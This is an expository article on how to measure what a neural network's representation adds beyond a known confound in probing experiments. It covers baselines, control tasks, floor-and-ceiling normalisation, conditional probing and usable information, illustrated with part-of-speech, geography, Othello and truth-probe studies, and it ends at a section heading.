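# Measuring what a representation adds beyond a known confound in probing experiments

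## What a probe measures and how a confound inflates it

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network computes between its input and its output. They run text through a trained language model, save the activations at one layer, and fit a simple classifier (very often a linear one) to predict a property that human annotators have marked, such as whether a word is a noun or whether an answer is true. When the classifier does well on new text, researchers usually conclude that the layer encodes the property, though this doesn't show that the network uses it.

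The usual interpretation of a probe's score can be wrong even when the score is genuine. The activations may encode a simpler feature that correlates with the property, and this confound may be enough to produce the score. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the activations improve prediction of the property when the confound is already known. They have several methods for this, which can give results that differ in size and even in sign on the same data.

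### The parts of the experiment

Part-of-speech tagging is a common task in which each word of a sentence gets a grammatical label. "Back" is a verb in "Janet will back the bill", an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), but a noun in "a small building in the back".

The representation, R, is the vector of activations at the position of "back", and the target, Y, is the tag. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes two separate rounds of training. The network first learns its own task (predicting words, for a language model), after which its weights stay frozen. The probe then learns to map R to Y from labelled examples. The researcher scores the probe on examples held out from its training, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can match its training labels without having found any regularity.

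Even when the test sentences are held out, most of their words will have appeared in training, and a word's most frequent tag is a very good guess at its tag. Jurafsky and Martin report that 85 to 86% of the distinct words in two English corpora have only one tag. The ambiguous words are common, so they make up 55 to 67% of running text, but one tag is usually more likely than the others. A tagger that ignores the sentence and gives every word its most frequent tag gets about 92% right. The best taggers and people both get about 97%.

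A probe that scores 92% from some deep layer may have recovered a grammatical analysis or only which word is at that position. Word identity is the confound in this experiment, meaning a variable in the world that is correlated with the target and could explain the probe's success without the computation of interest. An experimenter cannot put the confound itself into a regression, only measured features that stand in for it, which are called the baseline, B. For word identity, the baseline might be a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single 1 in the word's slot) or the network's own embedding of the word before any context is added.

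Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, fitted such probes to Llama-3-8B, an open language model. Accuracy was 0.92 from layer 30, near the output, but it was already 0.88 from the embedding layer, where a word's vector is the same in every sentence. They also ran a control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Each word gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and the task measures how well a probe learns these tags. On sparse features computed from layer 30, accuracy was 0.88 with the real tags and 0.54 with the random ones, and Bondielli and colleagues conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role.

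The embedding-layer score makes that hard to accept. A random-tag control measures how well a probe can memorise an arbitrary label for each word. But embeddings tend to place words of the same category near each other, so a probe can predict real tags from word identity far more easily than random ones.

A confound can also distort comparisons between layers. Several studies found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early contextual language model, than on the second. Hewitt and Liang point out that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so the difference may reflect only how easily a probe can identify the word.

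### Scores

Accuracy, the share of held-out examples the probe gets right, is the simplest score but discards the most information. Cross-entropy also uses the probe's probabilities. It is the average, over held-out examples, of the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. An example scores 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is 1/2, and 2 bits if it is 1/4. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

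When the target is a number, the probe is usually scored by R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. R-squared is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does only as well as guessing the mean, and it can be negative on held-out data.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), applies to yes-or-no targets. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a confound can change the scores without changing the AUROC. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example. Let T be the target and N a nuisance variable correlated with it, both 0 or 1. One score equals T and another equals T + 0.5N (any positive weight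 below 1 would work). The second score is 1 or 1.5 for every positive example and 0 or 0.5 for every negative one, so it ranks them perfectly. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though the second also depends on N.

Klein then looked for this in practice, using scores that separate surgeons from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, gender matched the occupational stereotype 90% of the time. Some scores from the model Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. Changing only the person's gender in a biography moved these scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the score.

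In safety research, the confound is usually the wording of a text rather than word identity. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, and compares activation probes with a control classifier that sees only weighted word counts from the response. On Gemma-3-12B, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, it trailed the probe by 0.03 to 0.08. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of model-internal information only insofar as it beats both the majority class and a classifier on the question text.

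### Information

Differences between scores are easier to reason about in terms of information, because there the pieces add up. The entropy of the target, H(Y), is the average uncertainty about Y before anyone has looked at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible labels. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R, and the mutual information is the reduction: I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R). Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already had B:

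I(R;Y|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,R)

The chain rule splits the information that B and R jointly provide about Y into the information from B alone and what R adds once B is known: I(B,R;Y) = I(B;Y) + I(R;Y|B).

Conditioning can increase information as well as decrease it. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives an example equivalent to flipping two fair coins and recording whether they differ. One coin alone carries no information about the other, but once the record is known, it determines the other, so the information rises from 0 bits to 1. A representation that looks useless alone may therefore add a lot of information to a baseline.

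The same lecture notes prove that a function of the input cannot carry more information about the target than the input does (the data-processing inequality). A representation is a function of the input, so it cannot add information about the target beyond a whole-input baseline.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that a probe's expected cross-entropy can never fall below H(Y|R). The excess measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between Y and R, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound.

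In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, word identity alone removed more than four fifths of the uncertainty about a word's tag. The tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, which a probe on one-hot word identity reduced to 0.64 and a probe on BERT, a contextual language model, reduced to 0.23. A probe on fastText vectors, pretrained embeddings that also ignore the sentence, reduced it to 0.39. Both baselines represent the same confound, word identity, but BERT's advantage is 0.41 bits over one-hot identity and 0.16 over fastText.

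In Basque, BERT's advantage over fastText was slightly negative: BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.29. This could not happen with perfect probes, since BERT's vector in principle determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the necessary function from finite data. Mutual information is defined without any limit on the predictor's computation, but real probes are limited, so conditional probing uses a restricted notion called usable information.

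### The noun and verb example

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical representation that encodes only the tags that word identity does not determine. In an invented language that illustrates this case, every word is a noun or a verb. In running text, 40% of tokens are words that are always nouns, 40% are words that are always verbs, and 20% are words that are equally likely to be either. The baseline B is word identity. The representation R gives the correct tag for the ambiguous words and the same constant for all the others.

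Nouns make up 40% plus half of 20%, so half of all tokens, and H(Y) is 1 bit.

The word determines the tag for 80% of tokens, and two tags are equally likely for the other 20%. Therefore, H(Y|B) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, and I(B;Y) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits.

R alone determines Y for the 20% of tokens that are ambiguous words. For the other 80%, R is a constant that shows the word is unambiguous but not which of the two equally common kinds it is, so Y is again a coin toss. That leaves H(Y|R) = 0.8 bits and I(R;Y) = 0.2 bits.

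Knowing both B and R leaves no uncertainty, so their joint score is 1 bit. The separate comparison, which is the score on R minus the score on B, gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits. The conditional gain, which is the joint score minus the score on B alone, is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 bits.

The same example works in the other scores, taking the best possible predictor in each case (for R-squared, code a noun as 1 and a verb as 0):

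| Score | B alone | R alone | B and R | Separate comparison | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, in bits | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| R-squared | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −0.30 | +0.02 |

The sign is the same in every row, but the size varies. The conditional gain in AUROC is only 0.02, even though R resolves every case the baseline leaves undecided. Small differences near the top of the AUROC scale, like those for Gemma above, do not necessarily represent small amounts of information.

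Minus 0.6 and plus 0.2 are both correct, but they measure different things. The separate comparison, minus 0.6, shows whether R or B predicts the tag better, which is useful to someone choosing between them. Someone who already has B needs the conditional gain, plus 0.2, which measures what R would add.

Real networks do hold information of the kind the invented R holds. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate probe for each of 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", so that word identity could not help. It also removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, and accuracy still averaged 0.94 on Pythia 1.4B and 0.90 on a model trained on child-scale amounts of text, where chance is 0.50. Unlike R, however, real representations also contain much of the confound. In the six models measured, word identity accounted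 for 19 to 38% of the variation between tokens, and the general noun–verb difference accounted for 1 to 3%.

### Five approaches

There are five main ways to take a known confound into account.

- Separate comparison scores one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, and subtracts.
- Conditional probing gives a probe the baseline and the representation together, and subtracts the score of a probe that has the baseline alone.
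- Residualising and concept erasure remove the confound before any probing, either by subtracting what a regression on the baseline predicts or by altering the representation until a given class of predictors can no longer recover the confound from it.
- The encoding probe, the method of *Beyond Decodability* (2026), reverses the regression and predicts the representation from interpretable features, with the target and the confound among them.
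- Designed data break the correlation at its source: the experimenter selects or writes examples in which the confound no longer predicts the target, as Houghton and colleagues did by staying within one word.

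## Scoring the representation and the baseline separately

To score the two separately, researchers fit one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtract the baseline's score from the representation's. Anyone who has the inputs, labels and data split of a published experiment can fit the baseline probe without the model's weights or activations. Separate probes also avoid the need to decide how to combine thousands of activations with a handful of simple features.

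This makes it a good first check on a published score. Suppose a probe predicts the locations of towns from a language model's activations, and the letters in the towns' names predict them equally well. The activations may still contain a map, but the probe's score is no longer evidence of one.

### Untrained networks and random labels

Hewitt and colleagues call this method baselined probing and cite Zhang and Bowman (2018) for it. Zhang and Bowman's baseline was a recurrent network with random weights. Probes on it tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained networks, which were clearly better only when the probes had fewer training examples. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify nearby words, and these were most accurate on the untrained networks. Because the trained networks had no advantage on this task, Zhang and Bowman concluded that the networks' advantage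 in tagging came from the linguistic properties they encoded.

Hewitt and Liang saw the same pattern in ELMo. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from the first contextual layer and 96.6% from the second, but it reached 96.3% from an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. Subtracting this separately measured baseline, training the contextual layers added 0.9 points at the first layer and 0.3 at the second.

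Their control tasks change the labels but not the features, giving each word one of 45 tags at random. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real tags, hardly better than the linear probe, but learned 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not improve selectivity.

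Linear probes were nearly as accurate on the untrained network as on ELMo's second layer, but their selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer depend less on word identity.

But selectivity reflects the probe's capacity to memorise more than it reflects the confound. The untrained network had learned nothing from context, yet a probe on it had a selectivity of 20.6, because real tags are easier than random ones to learn from word vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target.

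Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. Pimentel and colleagues point out that no probe can do much better on a control task than a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. Selecting for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to punish memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. It learned 74.48% of the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. Other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. That assumption fails because a random tag is a function of word identity, which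 representations do contain.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes with a better match to the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run (patching). Earlier states work more often, so position is a confound. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate, so a probe can still benefit from knowing the position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by a mean AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Comparing probes with this control is close to running a separate comparison with position as the baseline.

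### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues replaced random labels with a control function, c, which maps the representation to something simpler. Their main example takes BERT's vector for a word in a sentence, recovers which word it is, and looks up a vector for that word that ignores the sentence. The output c(R) is the baseline B. They define the gain as the information in R minus the information in B:

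gain = I(R;Y) − I(B;Y)

They then prove that the gain equals the conditional mutual information I(R;Y|B). By the chain rule, B and R together carry I(B;Y) + I(R;Y|B) of information about the target. But B is a function of R, so it adds nothing once R is known, and the two together carry just I(R;Y). Setting these expressions equal and subtracting I(B;Y) from both gives I(R;Y|B) = I(R;Y) − I(B;Y), which is the gain.

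The gain can be estimated without a joint probe because each of its terms involves only one set of features. Pimentel and colleagues trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the word vectors, then took the difference between their results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe the procedure as identical to baselined probing, even though the gain is defined as conditional information.

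The equality holds only if the baseline can be recovered from the representation. In the noun and verb example, R is the same constant for every unambiguous word, so the word can't be recovered from it, and the separate comparison gives −0.6 bits while the conditional information is +0.2 bits. Even when the baseline can be recovered, as with BERT, real probes extract less information than is available. The error in the estimated gain is the difference between the amounts the two probes miss, and it can make a positive gain appear negative, as it did in Basque. With fastText vectors as the baseline, the estimated gain for part-of-speech tags was positive in only five of eleven languages and as low as −0.13 bits in Turkish. For the grammatical relation between a word and its head, which depends more on context, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven, ranging from 0.05 bits in Turkish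 to 0.55 bits in English, where it was still only 12% of the uncertainty about the label.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, with perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the sentence adds to the word, I(sentence;Y|word). This quantity is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and would be the same for every representation that loses no information about the sentence. A measured gain is therefore informative about a representation only when compared with the information the sentence adds, and later work makes this comparison explicit.

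### Static word vectors against language models

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applies separate comparison to four published claims about language models. The baseline is static word embeddings, which give each word a single vector learned from the words it tends to occur with. A name or story gets the average of its words' vectors, so word order and context don't affect the result.

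The first two claims come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, an open language model. Barenholtz used their 39,585 places, 37,539 figures and data split. Three sets of static vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) reached an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The published Llama-2 scores are 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Word associations alone therefore yield more than half of Llama-2's R-squared, but a large gap remains.

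Part of the gap comes from shared names, because an average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns called Springfield. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article. The table covers only the places and figures that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open language model.

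| Representation | Places, R-squared (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Figures, R-squared | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
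| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Entity vectors have almost the same R-squared as Pythia on coordinates and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each entity vector already belongs to the right town or person, which a language model has to work out from the name, and Wikipedia is also the source of the datasets. Barenholtz calls the result an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the score once someone has identified the entity. Despite the similar R-squared on coordinates, the median error is 2,448 km for the entity vectors and 1,192 km for Pythia.

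Barenholtz then examined what the language models' advantage consists of. Guessing the average location of the places in a place's country would give an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For year of death, knowing only the century gives 1.00 after rounding. R-squared on these datasets therefore almost entirely measures whether a probe finds the right country or century. To measure how well the probes did within each country or century, Barenholtz subtracted each group's mean from the predictions and the true values and correlated what was left. Within countries, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, against 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe. Within centuries, every correlation was weak, including those for Llama-2-7B (0.12) and the entity vectors (0.14).

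Barenholtz concludes that the models' advantage is mostly coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide. Another result in the same paper weakens this conclusion for places.

In both language models, the activations order places within a country much better than these correlations suggest. Differences within countries make up only 3 to 4% of the variance, so getting them wrong barely worsens the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed everything a linear map could predict from the country label and fitted a new probe to the rest, the within-country correlations for Llama-2-7B rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could still predict lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains a good deal of information about position within a country that these word vectors lack.

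In a harder test, Barenholtz held out one whole continent at a time, and every representation predicted that continent's coordinates worse than a constant guess at the mean.

The other two claims concern inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported that 25 language models have a direction in activation space that separates descriptions of pain from control sentences. On their sentences, the models reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for averaged static vectors and 0.73 for the best classifier built on surface features such as keywords. The direction in every model could also separate pain from intense positive experiences, but the static vectors did much worse at this (0.66 to 0.71).

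Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. They did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used a replication in which a different model wrote stories about 12 emotions. Static vectors reached a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and picked the right emotion for 41 to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Directions built from only the 12 emotion words still reached 0.75 to 0.80. There is no language-model score on these stories from which to subtract the static score, so the results show only that stories can contain plenty of lexical evidence for an emotion even when the writer is told not to name it.

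### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A difference of 0.3 in R-squared means one thing if the baseline left 0.35 to gain and another if it left 0.8. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is the highest R-squared that any predictor can reach from the baseline B, and the ceiling is the highest that any predictor can reach from the full input X:

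floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|B)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

Here Var(Y|B) is the variance of the target that remains once B is known, and E averages it over the data. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. It is the R-squared counterpart of what the sentence adds to the word in Pimentel and colleagues' argument. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the representation's probe recovers:

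normalised score = (R-squared of R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does only as well as the baseline, and 1 means it predicts the target as well as the input allows. Garg's results for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, show why the rescaling matters. The target depends on both how variable a gene's activity is and how deeply each cell was sequenced, and the baseline uses sequencing depth alone. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But the baseline scored 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

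Nobody can compute the floor or the ceiling exactly except in simulations. Garg estimates them by fitting several kinds of regression, from linear models to boosted decision trees and a small neural network, and choosing among these models using separate data.

### Four published probes

Garg applied this to four well-known results on language and game models, using baselines that anyone can compute from the input. Scores in the table are R-squared for places and dates, and accuracy for the rest. Paired values are for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B.

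| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello, black or white, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
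| Othello, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

The geography baseline uses counts of two- to four-character sequences in each place name. It explains much of the variation in location, but for the world and the United States, the models recover most of the rest. In New York City, however, place names often contain boroughs and numbers, and spelling predicts their locations about as well as Llama-2-70B does and better than Llama-2-7B. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form maps of a city, but these scores can't distinguish a map from better use of the clues in the names.

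Barenholtz's figures show how much such a share depends on the floor. Character sequences (0.61) do slightly better on world places than averaged word vectors (0.50 to 0.59), but entity vectors reach 0.79. With entity vectors as the floor, Llama-2-7B would recover about half of the headroom, rather than 70%, on the places that have an entity vector. A count of character sequences uses only information from the probe's training data, so Garg's headroom includes everything the model learned from text. Entity vectors already contain information from Wikipedia, which leaves less for the model to add.

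Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, where placing a disc flips any opposing discs it traps. Li and colleagues (2022) took their probes' success as evidence that the model represents the board. Garg's richest baseline uses who placed each disc and when, but leaves out the flips. A linear probe for whether a square is black, white or empty scores lower than this baseline. The baseline uses boosted trees, which gives it an advantage over a linear probe, but a linear version still scores slightly higher than the probe (0.76 against 0.74). When the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe gets 99% right, far above what placement can explain. So the activations do reflect the flips, but a linear probe can recover them only with the relative labels.

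The truth probes come from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found directions that separate true statements from false ones. Within most of their datasets, wording predicts truth at about chance level. The exceptions include two datasets of number comparisons, where word and character counts reach 0.99 and 0.97, so a probe's success there is weak evidence. Transfer, a form of designed data, is better evidence. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons is at chance on Spanish–English translations, where the published probes get 97% right.

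The user-attribute probes of Chen and colleagues (2024) read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Baselines built on word and character counts match the probes within the margin of error, even when given only the user's turns. The conversations came from language models told to play users with those attributes, so the text was bound to contain cues to them. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Some of the cues also come from the style of the model that wrote the conversation, since baselines trained on GPT-3.5 conversations fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations.

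For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg didn't know the ceiling for the other three and set it to 1, which makes the denominator as large as possible and so lowers any positive share. For example, if the best possible predictor of world places from their names reached 0.95, Llama-2-70B's share would be 88% instead of 77%. The choice of ceiling can't change the share's sign, which depends only on whether the probe beats the floor. Errors in the floor matter more. A better baseline predictor would raise the floor and lower the share, so the two approximations bias the share in opposite directions, and Garg treats the shares as approximate. They are least reliable when the headroom is tiny. With a floor of 0.97, a probe that scores one point below the floor has a share of around −30%, so Garg compares the raw scores for user attributes.

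### How headroom vanishes

The target often depends on both the baseline and a hidden quantity Z that the model must infer from the rest of its input. Garg proves that the headroom can then shrink to zero in two ways.

One is weak target sensitivity: the target barely depends on Z, so the baseline predicts it almost as well as the full input does, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. If L(B) is the most that Y can change per unit of Z when the baseline is B, then

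headroom ≤ E[L(B)² Var(Z|B)] / Var(Y)

The other is weak identification: Y may depend strongly on Z, but the input reveals little about it, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. If Z can move Y by at most M, then

headroom ≤ M² I(X;Z|B) / (2 Var(Y))

with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In either case, even a perfect representation would score about the same as the baseline.

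Garg tested this on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. The input contains each study's estimate and its sampling variance σ², the noise due to a limited sample. The studies' true effects also differ, with a variance τ² that isn't in the input and has to be inferred from the spread of the estimates. The target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which is the sum of their 1/(σ² + τ²) values, and the baseline uses only the sampling variances. Because Garg wrote the simulation, numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling.

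Garg then shifted the data so that sampling noise made up 71% of a typical study's variance instead of 31%. These are the results for the largest transformer:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, R-squared | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered | 78% | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third and the model's prediction error rose twelvefold, but the share of the headroom did not fall. The headroom shrank mostly because the ceiling fell, so the main cause was weak identification rather than a breakdown of the representation. The shifted data contained less information about τ² for any predictor to use.

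The conditional gain, the improvement from adding R to a probe that already has B, would also have been misleading here. With linear probes, it fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the estimated headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain stayed at 95% of the headroom.

The 95% figure also shows that estimated ceilings can mislead. On the original data, a linear predictor given the full input reaches only 0.63, while the exact ceiling is 0.82. The same transformer therefore seems to recover 95% of the headroom measured against the linear predictor, but 78% measured against the exact ceiling. The model's error also rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a predictor that knows τ², so a stable share doesn't mean that it coped well with the shift. The share doesn't show how much of that increase was avoidable.

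### The penalty for discarding what the baseline has

Hewitt and colleagues' main objection applies to every comparison that scores the representation and the baseline separately, normalised or not. Subtracting the baseline's score penalises a representation for lacking information the baseline has, even if the representation contains other information that the baseline lacks. For example, a deep layer may discard word identity because the network no longer needs it, and the layer's score then falls even though it has lost nothing of interest.

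Garg replies that the normalised score is a lower bound on its conditional version, which replaces the R-squared of R with that of B and R together:

conditional normalised score = (R-squared of B and R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the best possible predictors, adding B to R can't reduce R-squared, so the conditional version is at least as large as the separate one. The difference is the information in B that R has discarded, as a share of the headroom. A separate comparison can therefore understate what the representation adds but can't overstate it. This holds for exact quantities, but with finite data the order can reverse, as it did by 0.01 on the shifted meta-analysis data.

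However, the normalised score can be a very loose lower bound on the conditional version. In the noun and verb example, the R-squared is 0.80 for the baseline, 0.20 for the representation and 1.00 for both together. The ceiling is 1 because the sentence determines the tag. The normalised score is therefore (0.20 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −3, while the conditional version is 1, meaning that the representation supplies everything the baseline lacks.

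Real representations usually keep more of the baseline than that. Adding static vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations raised Barenholtz's R-squared by at most 0.01, so the activations had kept almost everything in those vectors that a linear probe could use, and the separate comparison barely understated what they added. In Othello-GPT, the linear probe for black and white had a normalised score of −0.07 against a linear floor and a conditional score of 0.02, so the representation added almost nothing to disc placement. If a probe beats an accurate floor, the representation adds something, and no joint probe is needed to show it. If a probe falls below the floor, only a joint probe can distinguish a case like Othello-GPT from one like the nouns and verbs.

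## Giving the probe the baseline as well as the representation

A joint probe takes the baseline and the representation together, so the representation loses nothing by lacking what the baseline already supplies. Conditional probing, as Hewitt and colleagues set it out, has three steps:

1. Append a block of zeros to the baseline, as long as the representation, and train a probe on the result, [B; 0].
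2. Put the representation in place of the zeros and train a second probe of the same kind on [B; R].
3. Score both probes on held-out examples and subtract the first score from the second.

The difference is the conditional gain. The zeros only keep the two probes the same shape, so any other constant would work, and they could also be left out. The score can be accuracy or another metric, but with cross-entropy the gain estimates a well-defined amount of information.

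### Usable information

That amount differs from conditional mutual information, which doesn't limit the computation used to extract the information. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, though nobody without the key can use it. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt imagines two machines that are given hard logic puzzles. One returns the solution in a code made of two nonsense words, and the other returns a serial number unique to each puzzle. Both outputs have the same mutual information with the solution, but only the first makes the solution easy to get.

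Xu and colleagues (2020) defined a kind of information that depends on who is doing the predicting. The researcher first chooses a predictive family, V, which is the set of predictors that count (all linear classifiers, for example). The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing R is the cross-entropy of the best predictor in the family:

H_V(Y|R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(R)(Y)]

Here f(R)(Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R). If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals the mutual information between R and Y. Training a probe means searching V for the best predictor, and the probe's held-out cross-entropy estimates H_V(Y|R).

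Xu and colleagues' definition covers a single input. Conditional probing has two, so Hewitt and colleagues extended it. Every predictor now takes both B and R, and a predictor that doesn't know R receives some constant, a, instead:

H_V(Y|B) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(B, a)(Y)]

H_V(Y|B,R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(B, R)(Y)]

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

Conditional probing estimates the last line. The family V must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that a predictor can ignore any of its inputs. More exactly, for every f in V and every constant a, V must contain a predictor f′ that outputs f(B, a) whatever R is. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights on R can be set to zero and their intercept adjusted. Neural networks whose first layer is trained also meet it. A network with a frozen random first layer does not, because that layer mixes B and R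 before any trainable weight can separate them.

Optional ignorance is enough to prove that the gain can't be negative. Let f be the best predictor that receives only B. The family also contains a predictor f′ that receives both B and R but ignores R and makes the same predictions as f, so its cross-entropy is also H_V(Y|B). The best predictor with both inputs does at least as well as f′, so H_V(Y|B,R) ≤ H_V(Y|B), and the gain is zero or more.

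With B and R exchanged, the same argument shows that the conditional gain is never smaller than the separate comparison, just as with R-squared.

Both results hold for the best predictors on the whole population, but real probes can violate them. In Hewitt and colleagues' sentiment data, a probe on the fourth layer of the language model RoBERTa left 0.545 bits of uncertainty. Adding the embedding layer to its input raised this to 0.549, when it should have fallen or stayed the same. The proof also assumes that the probe is scored by the loss it minimises. A joint linear probe with a lower cross-entropy can still have a lower AUROC.

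### How the family changes the answer

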